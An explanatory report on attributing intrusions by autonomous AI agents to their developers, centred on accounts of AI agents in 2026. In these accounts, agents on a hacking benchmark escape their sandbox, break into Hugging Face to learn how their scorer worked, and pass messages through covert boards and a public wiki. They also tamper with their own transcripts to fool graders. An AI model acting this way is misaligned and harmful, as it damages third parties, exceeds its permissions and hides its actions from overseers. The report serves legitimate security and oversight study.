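# Attributing Intrusions by Autonomous AI Agents to the Developer Responsible

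## What it means to attribute an intrusion by an AI agent

In computer security, attribution means finding out who carried out an intrusion and who should be held responsible for it. An intrusion is unauthorised access to, or use of, someone else's computer system. Investigators have traced intrusions to governments since at least the late 1990s, and they could nearly always assume that a person was choosing the commands.

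That assumption can fail with AI agents. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands and work through many steps without a person directing each one. In 2025 and 2026, agents broke into real organisations' systems, sometimes on an attacker's orders and sometimes while carrying out a task for which no one had asked them to break in. The victim may have a detailed log of the intrusion but no suspect. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) drew on more than 17,000 recorded events but could not name the model behind them. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the models were its own.

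The developer, meaning the organisation that trained the model, is often the party a victim most wants to find, because it may hold records that explain the intrusion. But identifying the developer does not establish who ran the agent. The developer may have run it, sold access to a customer, or published the model's files for anyone to download.

### The usual evidence, and what changes with an agent

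The US Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the usual steps in attributing an intrusion. Investigators start with the techniques and any malware, then look for the infrastructure, such as the servers that sent the malware its instructions. They combine this with outside reporting and what they know about who would want to attack the victim. Finally, they state who they believe was responsible and how confident they are.

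*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) illustrates individual clues with cases, and most of the good clues exist because attackers are people with jobs and habits. Attackers reuse servers and code to save money and effort. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the spying tool Duqu, because the two shared modules that were not widely available. When the United States indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, prosecutors noted that the group's servers were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Careto's developers left Spanish slang in the spyware. Another group's code searched victims' machines for "NATO". The man behind the Silk Road drug market advertised it under a username he had also used in a post containing an email address with his real name. A researcher at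 the security firm CrowdStrike followed an online handle, "cpyy", to a named man, then to the man's photo album, and from the photographs to a Chinese army building in Shanghai.

Several of these clues weaken when software chooses the commands. Working hours are the clearest example, since an agent can run without breaks. Any remaining pattern in the timing comes from the person or program that starts the agent.

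Language is less clear-cut. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of how these models affect the study of authorship, finds that they make it much easier to hide one's own style or copy someone else's. It also cites work in which GPT-4o's imitations of an author could still be statistically distinguished from that author's real writing. So the text still carries traces of the model, but it may carry none of the person who typed the request.

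Malware changes as well. In June 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team documented a Russian tool, LAMEHUG, that requested its attack commands from a language model while it ran instead of carrying a fixed set. In a report on detecting such attacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect that agents' recognisable signatures will be harder to establish and will become outdated faster, though they acknowledge that almost nothing is known yet about these signatures.

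*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent's instructions contained the documented methods of one of five well-known hacking groups (three Russian, one Chinese, one North Korean). The agents attacked two simulated networks, one enterprise and one military, each with an AI defender, in 20 runs. Every run opened the same way, with scanning, a search for network services, and password guessing, whichever group the agent was imitating. In eight of the ten runs on the enterprise network, the agent also took over the defender's management software and used it to issue commands, which none of the five profiles called for. Differences between the groups appeared only late, in runs that got deep into the network.

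The attackers' shared habits make it harder for an analyst to tell one government's hackers from another's, but they may help identify the model, because they could come from Opus 4.6. The experiment cannot show whether they do, since every attacker in it ran on that model and nearly all of the work used one harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions). A different model might have begun its intrusions in exactly the same way.

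Addresses and accounts are more reliable evidence, because somebody still has to rent the servers and open the accounts. Even so, Hugging Face described an intruder that worked from many short-lived sandboxes, or closed computing environments, and staged its control channel on public services. The choice of target can mislead analysts in a new way. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI's models targeted Hugging Face because it stored the answers to a test they were taking. An analyst listing the states and criminals with a motive would not have found this motive.

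Attribution has always meant identifying who is attacking. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when an agent carries out the attack, attribution also requires identifying the model and the harness it runs in. These need to be identified separately, because the same model can be used with many harnesses, and vice versa.

### How, what and who

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. Technical attribution covers how the intruder got in, and from which machines, accounts and software. Operational attribution covers the design of the whole operation and what kind of actor could have mounted it. Strategic attribution covers who is responsible and why, and what response that calls for. Kuehn (2023) uses the same three levels in writing about accountability in cyberspace.

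Certainty usually falls at higher levels of attribution. Log files can show how an intruder got in, but a motive is a hypothesis that must be tested, often with evidence beyond the technical record, which may do little to help. In the MOONLIGHT MAZE case of 1998, a long series of thefts from US government networks, investigators added intercepted communications, human informants and old overhead imagery of suspect buildings before they attributed the intrusions to Russia with reasonable certainty. When the intruder is an AI agent, the most valuable outside source is likely to be a company's record of what the model received and produced.

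Rid and Buchanan also argue that attribution is a matter of degree, though people tend to speak of an intrusion as solved or unsolved. Its quality depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have, and how careful the intruder was. Governments decide when it is good enough to act on, and they put more effort into it when the damage is greater.

In this scheme, the identity of a model starts as a technical fact, like the name of a piece of malware. It can matter far more than that, because the victim may learn from it which company has the logs. But it does not by itself complete attribution at the operational level, since a crime gang, a teenager and a safety researcher can all rent the same model.

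*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) separates the possible answers slightly differently. One can attribute an intrusion to a machine, to the perpetrator at the keyboard, or to the adversary ultimately responsible. Lin's example is an attack on a US defence computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas whose owner, Karen, is uninvolved. George, in Greece, took over her machine and typed the commands. He is a Chinese citizen in a Russian crime group, and the head of that group recently had dinner with a Russian intelligence officer who complained about activity at the San Francisco site. The address of Karen's computer is easy to get. Identifying George is harder, and deciding whether the officer is ultimately responsible is partly a political and legal judgement.

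If an agent takes George's place, nobody is at the keyboard, and most of the difficulty moves to the last step, tracing the program to a party that can answer for it. Lin also restricts attribution, in the traditional sense, to foul play. A computer that misbehaves by accident raises other questions. An agent that breaks in unprompted fits neither category well, because it may exploit flaws and use stolen passwords to pursue a goal, as a human intruder would, even though no human intended a break-in.

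### The parties behind one intrusion

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) traces the practical difficulty of attribution to evidence being split between parties. The victim sees the agent's actions, while the company serving the model sees the requests and the account that sent them, but not what the agent then did with its tools. Neither can match its evidence to the other's without help. There are other parties besides these two, and one organisation may have several of these roles in a given case.

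| Party | What it decides | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model is trained | Its own training and test runs, and customers' requests if it serves the model itself |
| Operator (whoever set the agent running) | The task, the permissions and the machine the agent works from | The agent's full activity, if the operator kept logs |
| Harness builder | Which tools the model gets and how they execute | Little or nothing once other people run copies |
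| Hosting company | Whom it accepts as a customer | Model requests or network traffic, tied to an account |
| Outside tester | The conditions of a test, sometimes with safeguards off | The logs of that test |

An outside tester is easy to overlook when attributing an intrusion, but it may have chosen the conditions under which another company's model ran. Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel* discusses an agent run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. To measure the most the agent could do, the institute had deliberately given it internet access and disabled the model provider's filters against cyber misuse. GitHub, the code-sharing site, reportedly confirmed that the agent had broken its terms of use.

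*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agents interacting with people and with each other, discusses whether responsibility should lie with an agent's owner, the user who triggered the behaviour, or the organisation that deployed the agent. It leaves the question open and notes that responsibility is even less clear when agents trigger each other's behaviour.

### Three situations

Most of the confusion over "the developer responsible" goes away once the situation is clear.

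In one case, a developer runs its own agent for training or testing, and the agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter. The developer is also the operator. It trained the model, set the task and built or chose the environment that failed to contain the agent, so "the developer responsible" means the origin of the intrusion in every factual sense.

In another, a customer's agent goes wrong. Chocron and colleagues give the examples of a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service, and a browsing agent that reads a malicious instruction on a web page and sends out private data. The developer trained the model that produced the commands, but the customer wrote the task and granted the access, and in the browsing case a stranger wrote the malicious instruction. Here "the developer responsible" means the source of the model, and perhaps of a flaw in it. How much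 the developer is to blame depends on what the customer asked for.

In the remaining case, a person directs an agent to attack. The developer is then more like a tool supplier, and identifying it is mainly a way to find the attacker's account. The attacker may use tools from more than one supplier. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who combined Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies, so each company could have seen only part of the work.

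All three situations can look identical to the victim, down to the exact commands. They differ in the instructions the agent received, which the operator and whoever served the model normally hold. A headline that a company's AI hacked someone could therefore describe any of the three, and a victim who has correctly identified the model still does not know which one happened.

Attributing an intrusion to a developer does not settle whether that developer is legally liable. Alston & Bird (2026) point out that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they find the matter more complex when an autonomous agent does it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the same doubt about the company behind the agent. The difficulty is intent, which the Act requires,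 according to law firms cited in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. They said that no court had yet considered how to establish intent when a program caused the intrusion. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, sees a possible gap in British law too, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do such harm should be an offence. Negligence claims may prove easier, since each new incident makes it harder to argue that the next was unforeseeable. The rules on when a state is responsible for hackers' actions, familiar from cases such as the NotPetya malware, are a separate body of law written for governments.

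### Who can look it up

How much a developer can help depends on how people access its model. Users reach a hosted model through a provider's service, so every request passes through the provider's systems. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider records the input, output, time, session and account for each request. They also assume, without testing this, that the provider keeps those records long enough for someone to trace an intrusion to a customer, at least in principle.

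An open-weight model is one whose files are public. If someone downloads the files and runs the model privately, only that person can see how it is used, and the developer has no account to suspend. Many people instead use open-weight models through companies that serve them for a fee, such as Fireworks AI, and those companies can log requests just as the provider of a closed model can. In that case, identifying the host is more useful than identifying the developer, who may know nothing about the intrusion.

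Operators can also reveal which model they used by mistake. Pasquini and colleagues describe a campaign in which the attacker accidentally left session logs and configuration files exposed. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, used them to identify the DeepSeek model and the Hermes Agent harness behind the campaign.

Who has access to a model also affects how useful its identity is as evidence. If the developer has kept the model in-house, recognising it almost identifies the operator, unless the model was stolen. If thousands of customers rent it, recognising it leads investigators to a company whose logs can be searched for the customer responsible. If anyone can download it, recognising it identifies only the organisation that trained it.

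### False flags, confidence and odds

A false flag is evidence that an intruder plants to make an intrusion look like someone else's work. Rid and Buchanan warn that language clues are fairly easy to fake and working hours are also easy to fake, although investigators still use both as corroboration.

Balassone and colleagues think agents make this kind of deception easy. In their successful runs, between 55% and 80% of the techniques they observed appeared in the official profile of the group the agent was imitating, and the imitation took no more than a page of instructions. They argue that an intruder from anywhere could pass for a Russian or North Korean unit. The figures are weaker support for this than they appear. Many groups steal passwords and move between machines in similar ways, so a high overlap with one group's profile does not show a lower overlap with another's. None of the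 runs used custom malware, encrypted control channels or measures to destroy evidence, and an experienced analyst would notice their absence in an intrusion supposedly carried out by an elite intelligence service. The experiment does show that a list of techniques is now poor evidence on its own.

Because any single clue can mislead, investigators attach a confidence level to each claim. The Congressional Research Service, following a 2018 guide from the US Director of National Intelligence, lists three levels. High confidence means the evidence supports the claim beyond a reasonable doubt, with no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, but alternatives are possible. Low confidence means the evidence favors a particular actor but has significant gaps. Claims about the same case can have different levels. For example, Hugging Face stated without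 qualification that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion into its systems, but said in the same document that it did not know which model the agent used.

The Congressional Research Service also ranks the sources of attribution claims. It puts courts and government statements first, then security firms, then anonymous officials in the press, and last the victim's own accusations, which it treats as conjecture. The ranking has no obvious place for a developer that reports an intrusion by its own model. Such an admission is persuasive because it is against the developer's interest, but SANS Internet Storm Center advises some scepticism because "our model escaped and hacked a partner" also advertises how capable the model is.

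There is a more exact way to say how much a clue is worth. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true. It enters a one-line formula:

**prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator initially sees a 10% chance that developer A's model was behind an intrusion, which is odds of 1 to 9. The intruder's scripts contain a quirk that occurs in 60% of sessions with A's models and 5% of sessions with other developers' models. The likelihood ratio is 60/5, or 12, so the posterior odds are 12 to 9, a probability of about 57%. Although the quirk is 12 times as common with A's models, there is still about a 43% chance that A's model was not responsible.

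By the same arithmetic, the possibility of a false flag weakens a clue. Suppose a comment naming A's model appears in 20% of A's sessions and, by accident, in 1% of others, a ratio of 20. If one in ten of the other intruders would plant that comment deliberately, its frequency among them rises to about 11%, and the ratio drops below 2. A clue that is equally common under every explanation has a ratio of 1 and doesn't favor any of them. For example, all 20 of the imitation runs opened with scanning and password guessing, so those actions don't help identify which group was attacking.

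Likelihood ratios from several clues can be multiplied together only if the clues are independent under each explanation, so ten oddities that all come from one harness's default settings count as one clue. The alternative explanation has to include models that nobody has thought to test.

Rid and Buchanan argue that no routine can calculate an attribution, and they object to formulas that give guesswork a false air of precision. They are probably right about hackers in a foreign ministry, because nobody knows how often such people would leave a given clue. But researchers can run an AI model a thousand times and count how often it leaves the clue, though they still have to get the prior odds from another source.

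## Hugging Face, July 2026: an intruder the victim could not name

Hugging Face runs a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July 2026, an intruder used malicious datasets to run code on the company's servers, then took credentials from them and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. The company was sure that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion but could not identify whose agent it was.

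Hugging Face suggested that the agent might be running on either a hosted model that someone had jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Neither suggestion was right. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model inside OpenAI, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that the company was testing with some safeguards switched off. Both suggestions assumed that somebody had meant to attack, so Hugging Face could not have reached the right answer by choosing between them, however much evidence it had.

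### What Hugging Face had to work with

Few victims have as much evidence as Hugging Face did. Its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counts 17,613 actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The agents had worked from a sandbox they had taken over at another company. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face copied some of their logs from the sandbox, and these were the best logs it had. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's account of this. Investigators could match commands in the sandbox to their effects on Hugging Face's servers.

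The logs were harder to read because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an ordinary search found only a quarter of the secrets in it, and the team found the rest after reproducing the encoding key. Safety filters on commercial models blocked the team's requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's attack logs from an attack. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines.

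All of this produced excellent technical attribution. The clues to who was responsible were weaker.

Hugging Face thought the harness looked like one built for security research. This was reasonable, since the agents were taking a hacking test, but criminals can run the same software.

The speed and volume of the activity showed Hugging Face that it was automated, but not whether one agent or several hundred were involved. Hugging Face's timeline describes a single agent that rebuilt its tools each time a short-lived sandbox started from scratch. OpenAI's records later showed that about 700 agents took part and passed tools and credentials to one another.

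The targets were more informative. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two benchmarks that test whether AI models can exploit software flaws. Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder browsed cybersecurity datasets and ignored what a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. This makes an ordinary criminal less likely. It fits a model cheating on a test, but also a developer stealing answers to train on, and many organisations run these benchmarks.

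The agents had not rented any servers, so their command channels did not readily identify who was responsible. The agents sent instructions and results through more than a hundred single-use addresses at a service for capturing web requests, through text-pasting sites, and through public datasets on Hugging Face itself. The companies running those services might have connection logs, but they would not have a paying customer to identify.

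The launch point was a CyberGym application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left poorly protected. An investigator who traced the traffic back to it would have found another victim. Modal said nobody had compromised its platform. Logs recovered from the application added to the evidence about the intrusion's purpose, because they included submissions to an evaluation as well as attack commands.

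So a careful analyst could have concluded by mid-July that the intruder probably came from someone testing or training an AI on hacking problems. That could still have been a developer, a government institute, a university or a security firm.

### OpenAI's side, by date

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The agents had been taking ExploitGym in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could fetch software packages through an internal OpenAI server running Artifactory, JFrog's package server software. Agents found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. They also used it to leave each other messages, at first in files and later as directory names.

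| Date in 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | | Agents gain administrator rights on Artifactory. An alert about port scanning leads responders to the ExploitGym run. |
| 4–7 July | | Agents overload Artifactory and it goes down. Responders find the compromise, rebuild the server and restart hacking evaluations. |
| 8–10 July | | Agents reach the internet again, take over the sandbox on Modal and find 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials. |
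| 11–13 July | Agents break in and spread. Hugging Face cuts them off on 13 July. | The evaluations continue. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. | |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data. |
| 19 July | | An alert at 12:03 UTC leads responders back to ExploitGym. They begin stopping the runs at 17:37. |
| 20 July | Hugging Face confirms that it has already revoked two of the credentials. | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and get in touch. |
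| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role. |

The June alert came two weeks before the intrusion. Responders who followed it up worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the outage, responders found an administrator-level compromise, including an unauthorised user account and plugins that could execute commands. They removed the shared password, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company thought it had fixed the problem.

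On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run had already used six exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository on the site and build a small web relay there. At about the same time, an internal team noticed agents accessing the internet against the rules. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May activity to the July intrusion, but concedes in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

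These alerts matter for attribution as well as for safety. When Hugging Face described its intruder on 16 July, OpenAI already had a record, less than two weeks old, of a compromise by its own agents. Nobody seems to have connected the two. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. The company first responded to the news by asking whether it was itself a victim.

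Accounts differ on the date of that first contact. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference and puts the contact on 16 July. OpenAI's written report gives 17 July. The discrepancy is minor because both accounts describe a customer's enquiry rather than a confession.

A Reuters story conflicts more seriously with OpenAI's account. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that two people told Reuters OpenAI realised its agent was the source on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's post. If they are right, OpenAI knew for about four days before it told the victim. OpenAI's written report is more specific and explains how the discovery came about on 20 July. The two people may have confused the enquiry with the discovery. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a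 hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* says Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role only in the week of 20 July, which fits either version. No outside reviewer has examined how OpenAI's investigation unfolded, so the only evidence of when it first suspected itself is its own account and that of two anonymous people.

### Why the credentials settled it

The alert on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure, not Hugging Face. A monitoring tool had flagged unusual requests from accounts tied to Artifactory. Responders followed the agents' files to an account at a storage company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to an uninvolved user whose password had leaked, and the agents had been using it to store stolen data and attack code. The files included Hugging Face credentials.

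OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about those credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them while responding to the intrusion. It also said that it had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

A credential of this kind is a long random string, so two investigations will not find the same one by chance. Either both are looking at the same intruder, or two intruders obtained the same credential. The second explanation deserves some weight because the agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. OpenAI does not say whether the two matching credentials came from that dataset or from inside Hugging Face's systems. It says only that the match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

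The other two matches make coincidence very hard to believe. An unrelated intruder would have had to find the same leaked credentials, pick the same stranger's storage account as a hiding place, and leave the name of OpenAI's package server in the evidence. Anyone staging a false flag would have had to plant matching evidence inside both companies.

Hugging Face could not have identified the developer from the agents' behaviour. Many models, given a security harness and a hard enough task, might scan, steal credentials and hide their traffic in public services. To work out a likelihood ratio, Hugging Face would have needed samples from each candidate model, and nobody outside OpenAI had samples from the research model. Even a distinctive habit would have meant little to Hugging Face. For example, the first command the agents ran as root in the sandbox on Modal printed "ZZROOTSTART". Agents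 on OpenAI's internal board began their messages with "zz", apparently because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. The resemblance could be a coincidence, and only someone who had seen the board could have noticed it.

The credentials led directly to the computers where the agents were running, and OpenAI looked up the models afterwards. One would expect attribution to go the other way, with investigators recognising a model, tracing it to its developer and then asking for the logs. The match worked because Hugging Face knew which credentials it had revoked and OpenAI had preserved the files in the storage account before removing them.

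### Dividing the work between two models

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had driven the intrusion, "including GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it added that the pre-release model was an internal research prototype, "never intended for public release". The August report attributes most of the intrusion to this prototype, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents.

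Internal records made it possible to separate the two models' actions, which no victim could have done. Agents running the research model carried out the main chain of the attack, from reading files on Hugging Face's servers to downloading private code. Sol agents played a smaller part. One checked that exposed credentials worked and created a repository. Another ran code on a Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials, but could not get further. Two more read small amounts of protected data, one using a credential it got from the message board.

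The Sol agent that ran code used the same exploit as the research model's agents. This is a serious problem for identifying a model from an attack, because when agents share tools, the commands that reach the victim may reflect the model that wrote the tool rather than the one running it. An investigator could therefore fingerprint the code accurately and still attribute the attack to the wrong model.

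The split is also convenient for OpenAI, which sells access to Sol but not to the prototype, and that is a reason for someone other than OpenAI to check the split.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's own report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

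The reviewers' main sources were a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched for every agent that had accessed the board and supplied 1,196 more transcripts, some of them overlapping. To test how complete the set was, the reviewers picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small pieces missing.

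With this material, Wijk and colleagues could attribute single steps to single agents. An agent called 38148c found the working credentials on 10 July and discovered how to read files from Hugging Face's servers the next morning. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 was the first to run code there. Even inside OpenAI, the names were not entirely reliable, because the agents chose their own and anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another, and some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically.

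The reviewers estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on Sol. Sol's share depends on which agents one counts, since it produced 122, or about 10%, of the 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. The reviewers could not compare the research model's behaviour with the transcripts because OpenAI had locked the model away and they could not run it. They relied largely on OpenAI's labels to identify the model.

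On other points the review rests on much more than the developer's word. It would be extremely hard to fake more than a thousand very long transcripts that agree with tens of thousands of messages. The timing also matches the victim's evidence. Activity on the board peaked on 11 July, when Hugging Face recorded 7,677 actions, 44% of its total. The agents' reasoning shows them recognising one of Hugging Face's production servers by its hostname as they broke in, and noticing on 13 July that their stolen credentials had stopped working. Hugging Face published its detailed timeline after the companies had started to cooperate, so the two records are not fully independent. But Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 events before it knew about OpenAI's role.

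The reviewers also revised OpenAI's July explanation of the motive, which was that the models were after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers. Those agents expected the test's scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer they had not earned, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. An outside analyst who saw stolen benchmark solutions would reasonably, but mostly wrongly, have inferred that the intruder wanted solutions.

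The review fell short of a full audit. OpenAI set the period examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The reviewers did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, did not see its technical report in advance, and relied on the two companies for some technical details of the break-in. Outside researchers identified activity by the agents on a German wiki that neither August report covers.

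OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. It limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, so the reviewers paraphrased the rest. It withheld some figures, the names of some other services, and some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The reviewers say that, apart from redactions they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside reviewers, and say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by the findings.

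The evidence itself has two further problems. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the reviewers had agents running Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. The reviewers did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out, and they found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

Some of the agents had also tampered with their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The examples the reviewers found were small tests intended to fool the automated scorer, and the preparations were visible. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered output in the transcripts it gave the reviewers, though the companies may be describing different logs.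 A developer's logs are trustworthy only to the extent that the agent is kept from interfering with the system that records it.

The two companies' accounts also disagree on smaller points. Hugging Face's reconstruction shows the agents running commands as root in the sandbox on Modal by 04:01 UTC on 9 July. The first root access there that OpenAI confirmed was at 11:34. Each company probably had only part of the record. The difference does not put the attribution in doubt, but it would matter in a dispute over who could have stopped the agents and when.

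### If OpenAI had said nothing

Suppose OpenAI had found the credentials on 20 July, deleted the files and kept quiet. Hugging Face would still have had several leads.

The best clue was probably the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI says it appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, but does not give the name or say when Hugging Face found it. An analyst could have recognised it immediately if it contained OpenAI's domain, but an obscure internal label might have meant nothing until OpenAI explained it. Hugging Face had not publicly named OpenAI by 20 July, which suggests that the hostname alone was not enough, or that nobody had yet understood it.

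Network addresses might also have identified OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues note that Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Ordinary traffic from OpenAI's addresses would prove nothing, because OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and its products fetch web pages for a great many users. A request from one of those addresses that carried a stolen credential would be far stronger evidence, and there may have been some. On 12 July an agent downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file to OpenAI's research environment through Artifactory. Hugging Face's logs should show where the file went if its servers sent it directly, but would show another service's address if the file passed through that service.

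The companies in between also had evidence. Artifactory had fetched files from the Organization 1 account, and agents had used Artifactory to reach the sandbox on Modal, so either company's records could have led to OpenAI's network. Hugging Face could not have forced anyone to hand them over, but the FBI could have obtained them through legal process. According to the Reuters account, the FBI knew about the intrusion before OpenAI got in touch about its role.

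Public traces would have helped less. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces some of the scripts to two Hugging Face accounts, newpc360 and newpcQQ. It notes that the agents labelled many of their control scripts "_c2", security shorthand for command and control. Such labels are common in hacking exercises, but a real attacker would be unlikely to use them. The last ten digits of one repository name, read as a standard computer timestamp, give 11:08 UTC on 11 July. Other names contain five-digit numbers, and the agents often took their own names from the numbers of their benchmark tasks. If these are task numbers too, they would tie the accounts to the benchmark, though not to the company running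 it. Both analyses also came after OpenAI's admission, which made signs of a test much easier to recognize.

A criminal investigation would probably have traced the intrusion to OpenAI's network eventually. Hugging Face working alone might have suspected OpenAI but would have struggled to prove it. Neither would easily have got further than the network, because traffic from OpenAI could come from a customer misusing one of its products, an employee, a hacker who had broken into OpenAI, or a test that had gone wrong. Only OpenAI had the instructions needed to tell these apart. Without its cooperation or a court order, investigators might never have learned of the research model.

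OpenAI's own discovery was also less certain than it looks in hindsight. The Record questioned whether the company would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not used an open-weight model to analyse its logs. OpenAI's later account partly answers this, because its responders found the Hugging Face credentials themselves. But they were looking only because of an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI says those attacks played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert, and OpenAI might have continued to see itself only as a concerned customer.

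## The German wiki: outside researchers identify OpenAI's agents

On 4 September 2026, nine days after OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen revealed that another group of agents had used an old German-language wiki as a message board. The four researchers had no access to OpenAI's records, but in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, they concluded from public data that about 18,000 posts came from agents running inside OpenAI. The company confirmed the next day that the agents were its own.

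Most of the posts were on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old site that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Anyone could edit it, so posting there was not a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But the agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, and they also impersonated the site's moderators and tried to exploit flaws in the wiki's software. Whether this was an intrusion is debatable, and the answer affects how much blame OpenAI deserves for keeping quiet about it.

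### How the researchers found the posts

After the Hugging Face intrusion, the researchers looked for other agents that had left traces online. They reasoned that a developer might try to make its agents read-only by allowing only GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page. By convention, GET requests change nothing on a site, but some old software accepts edits made through them.

*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the researchers next asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, what kinds of software had this weakness. The model listed forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for specific examples, UseModWiki, which appears to be the software behind DSE wiki, came second among the wikis. They also asked OpenAI's Sol where it would look for message boards if it went rogue, according to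 *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Kimi's answer helped the search, but it also shows that the agents' choice of wiki is poor evidence of who built them, because a model from a different developer had suggested the same software.

DSE wiki keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could read most of what the agents had written and rebuild most of the pages that a moderator had deleted. The site also publishes its visitors' network addresses, which showed the researchers who had read the posts as well as who had written them. Such information is normally in a victim's server logs, which outsiders see only if the victim releases them. Because the wiki's records are public, anyone could check the researchers' work, and the researchers also published a copy of the data with personal details removed.

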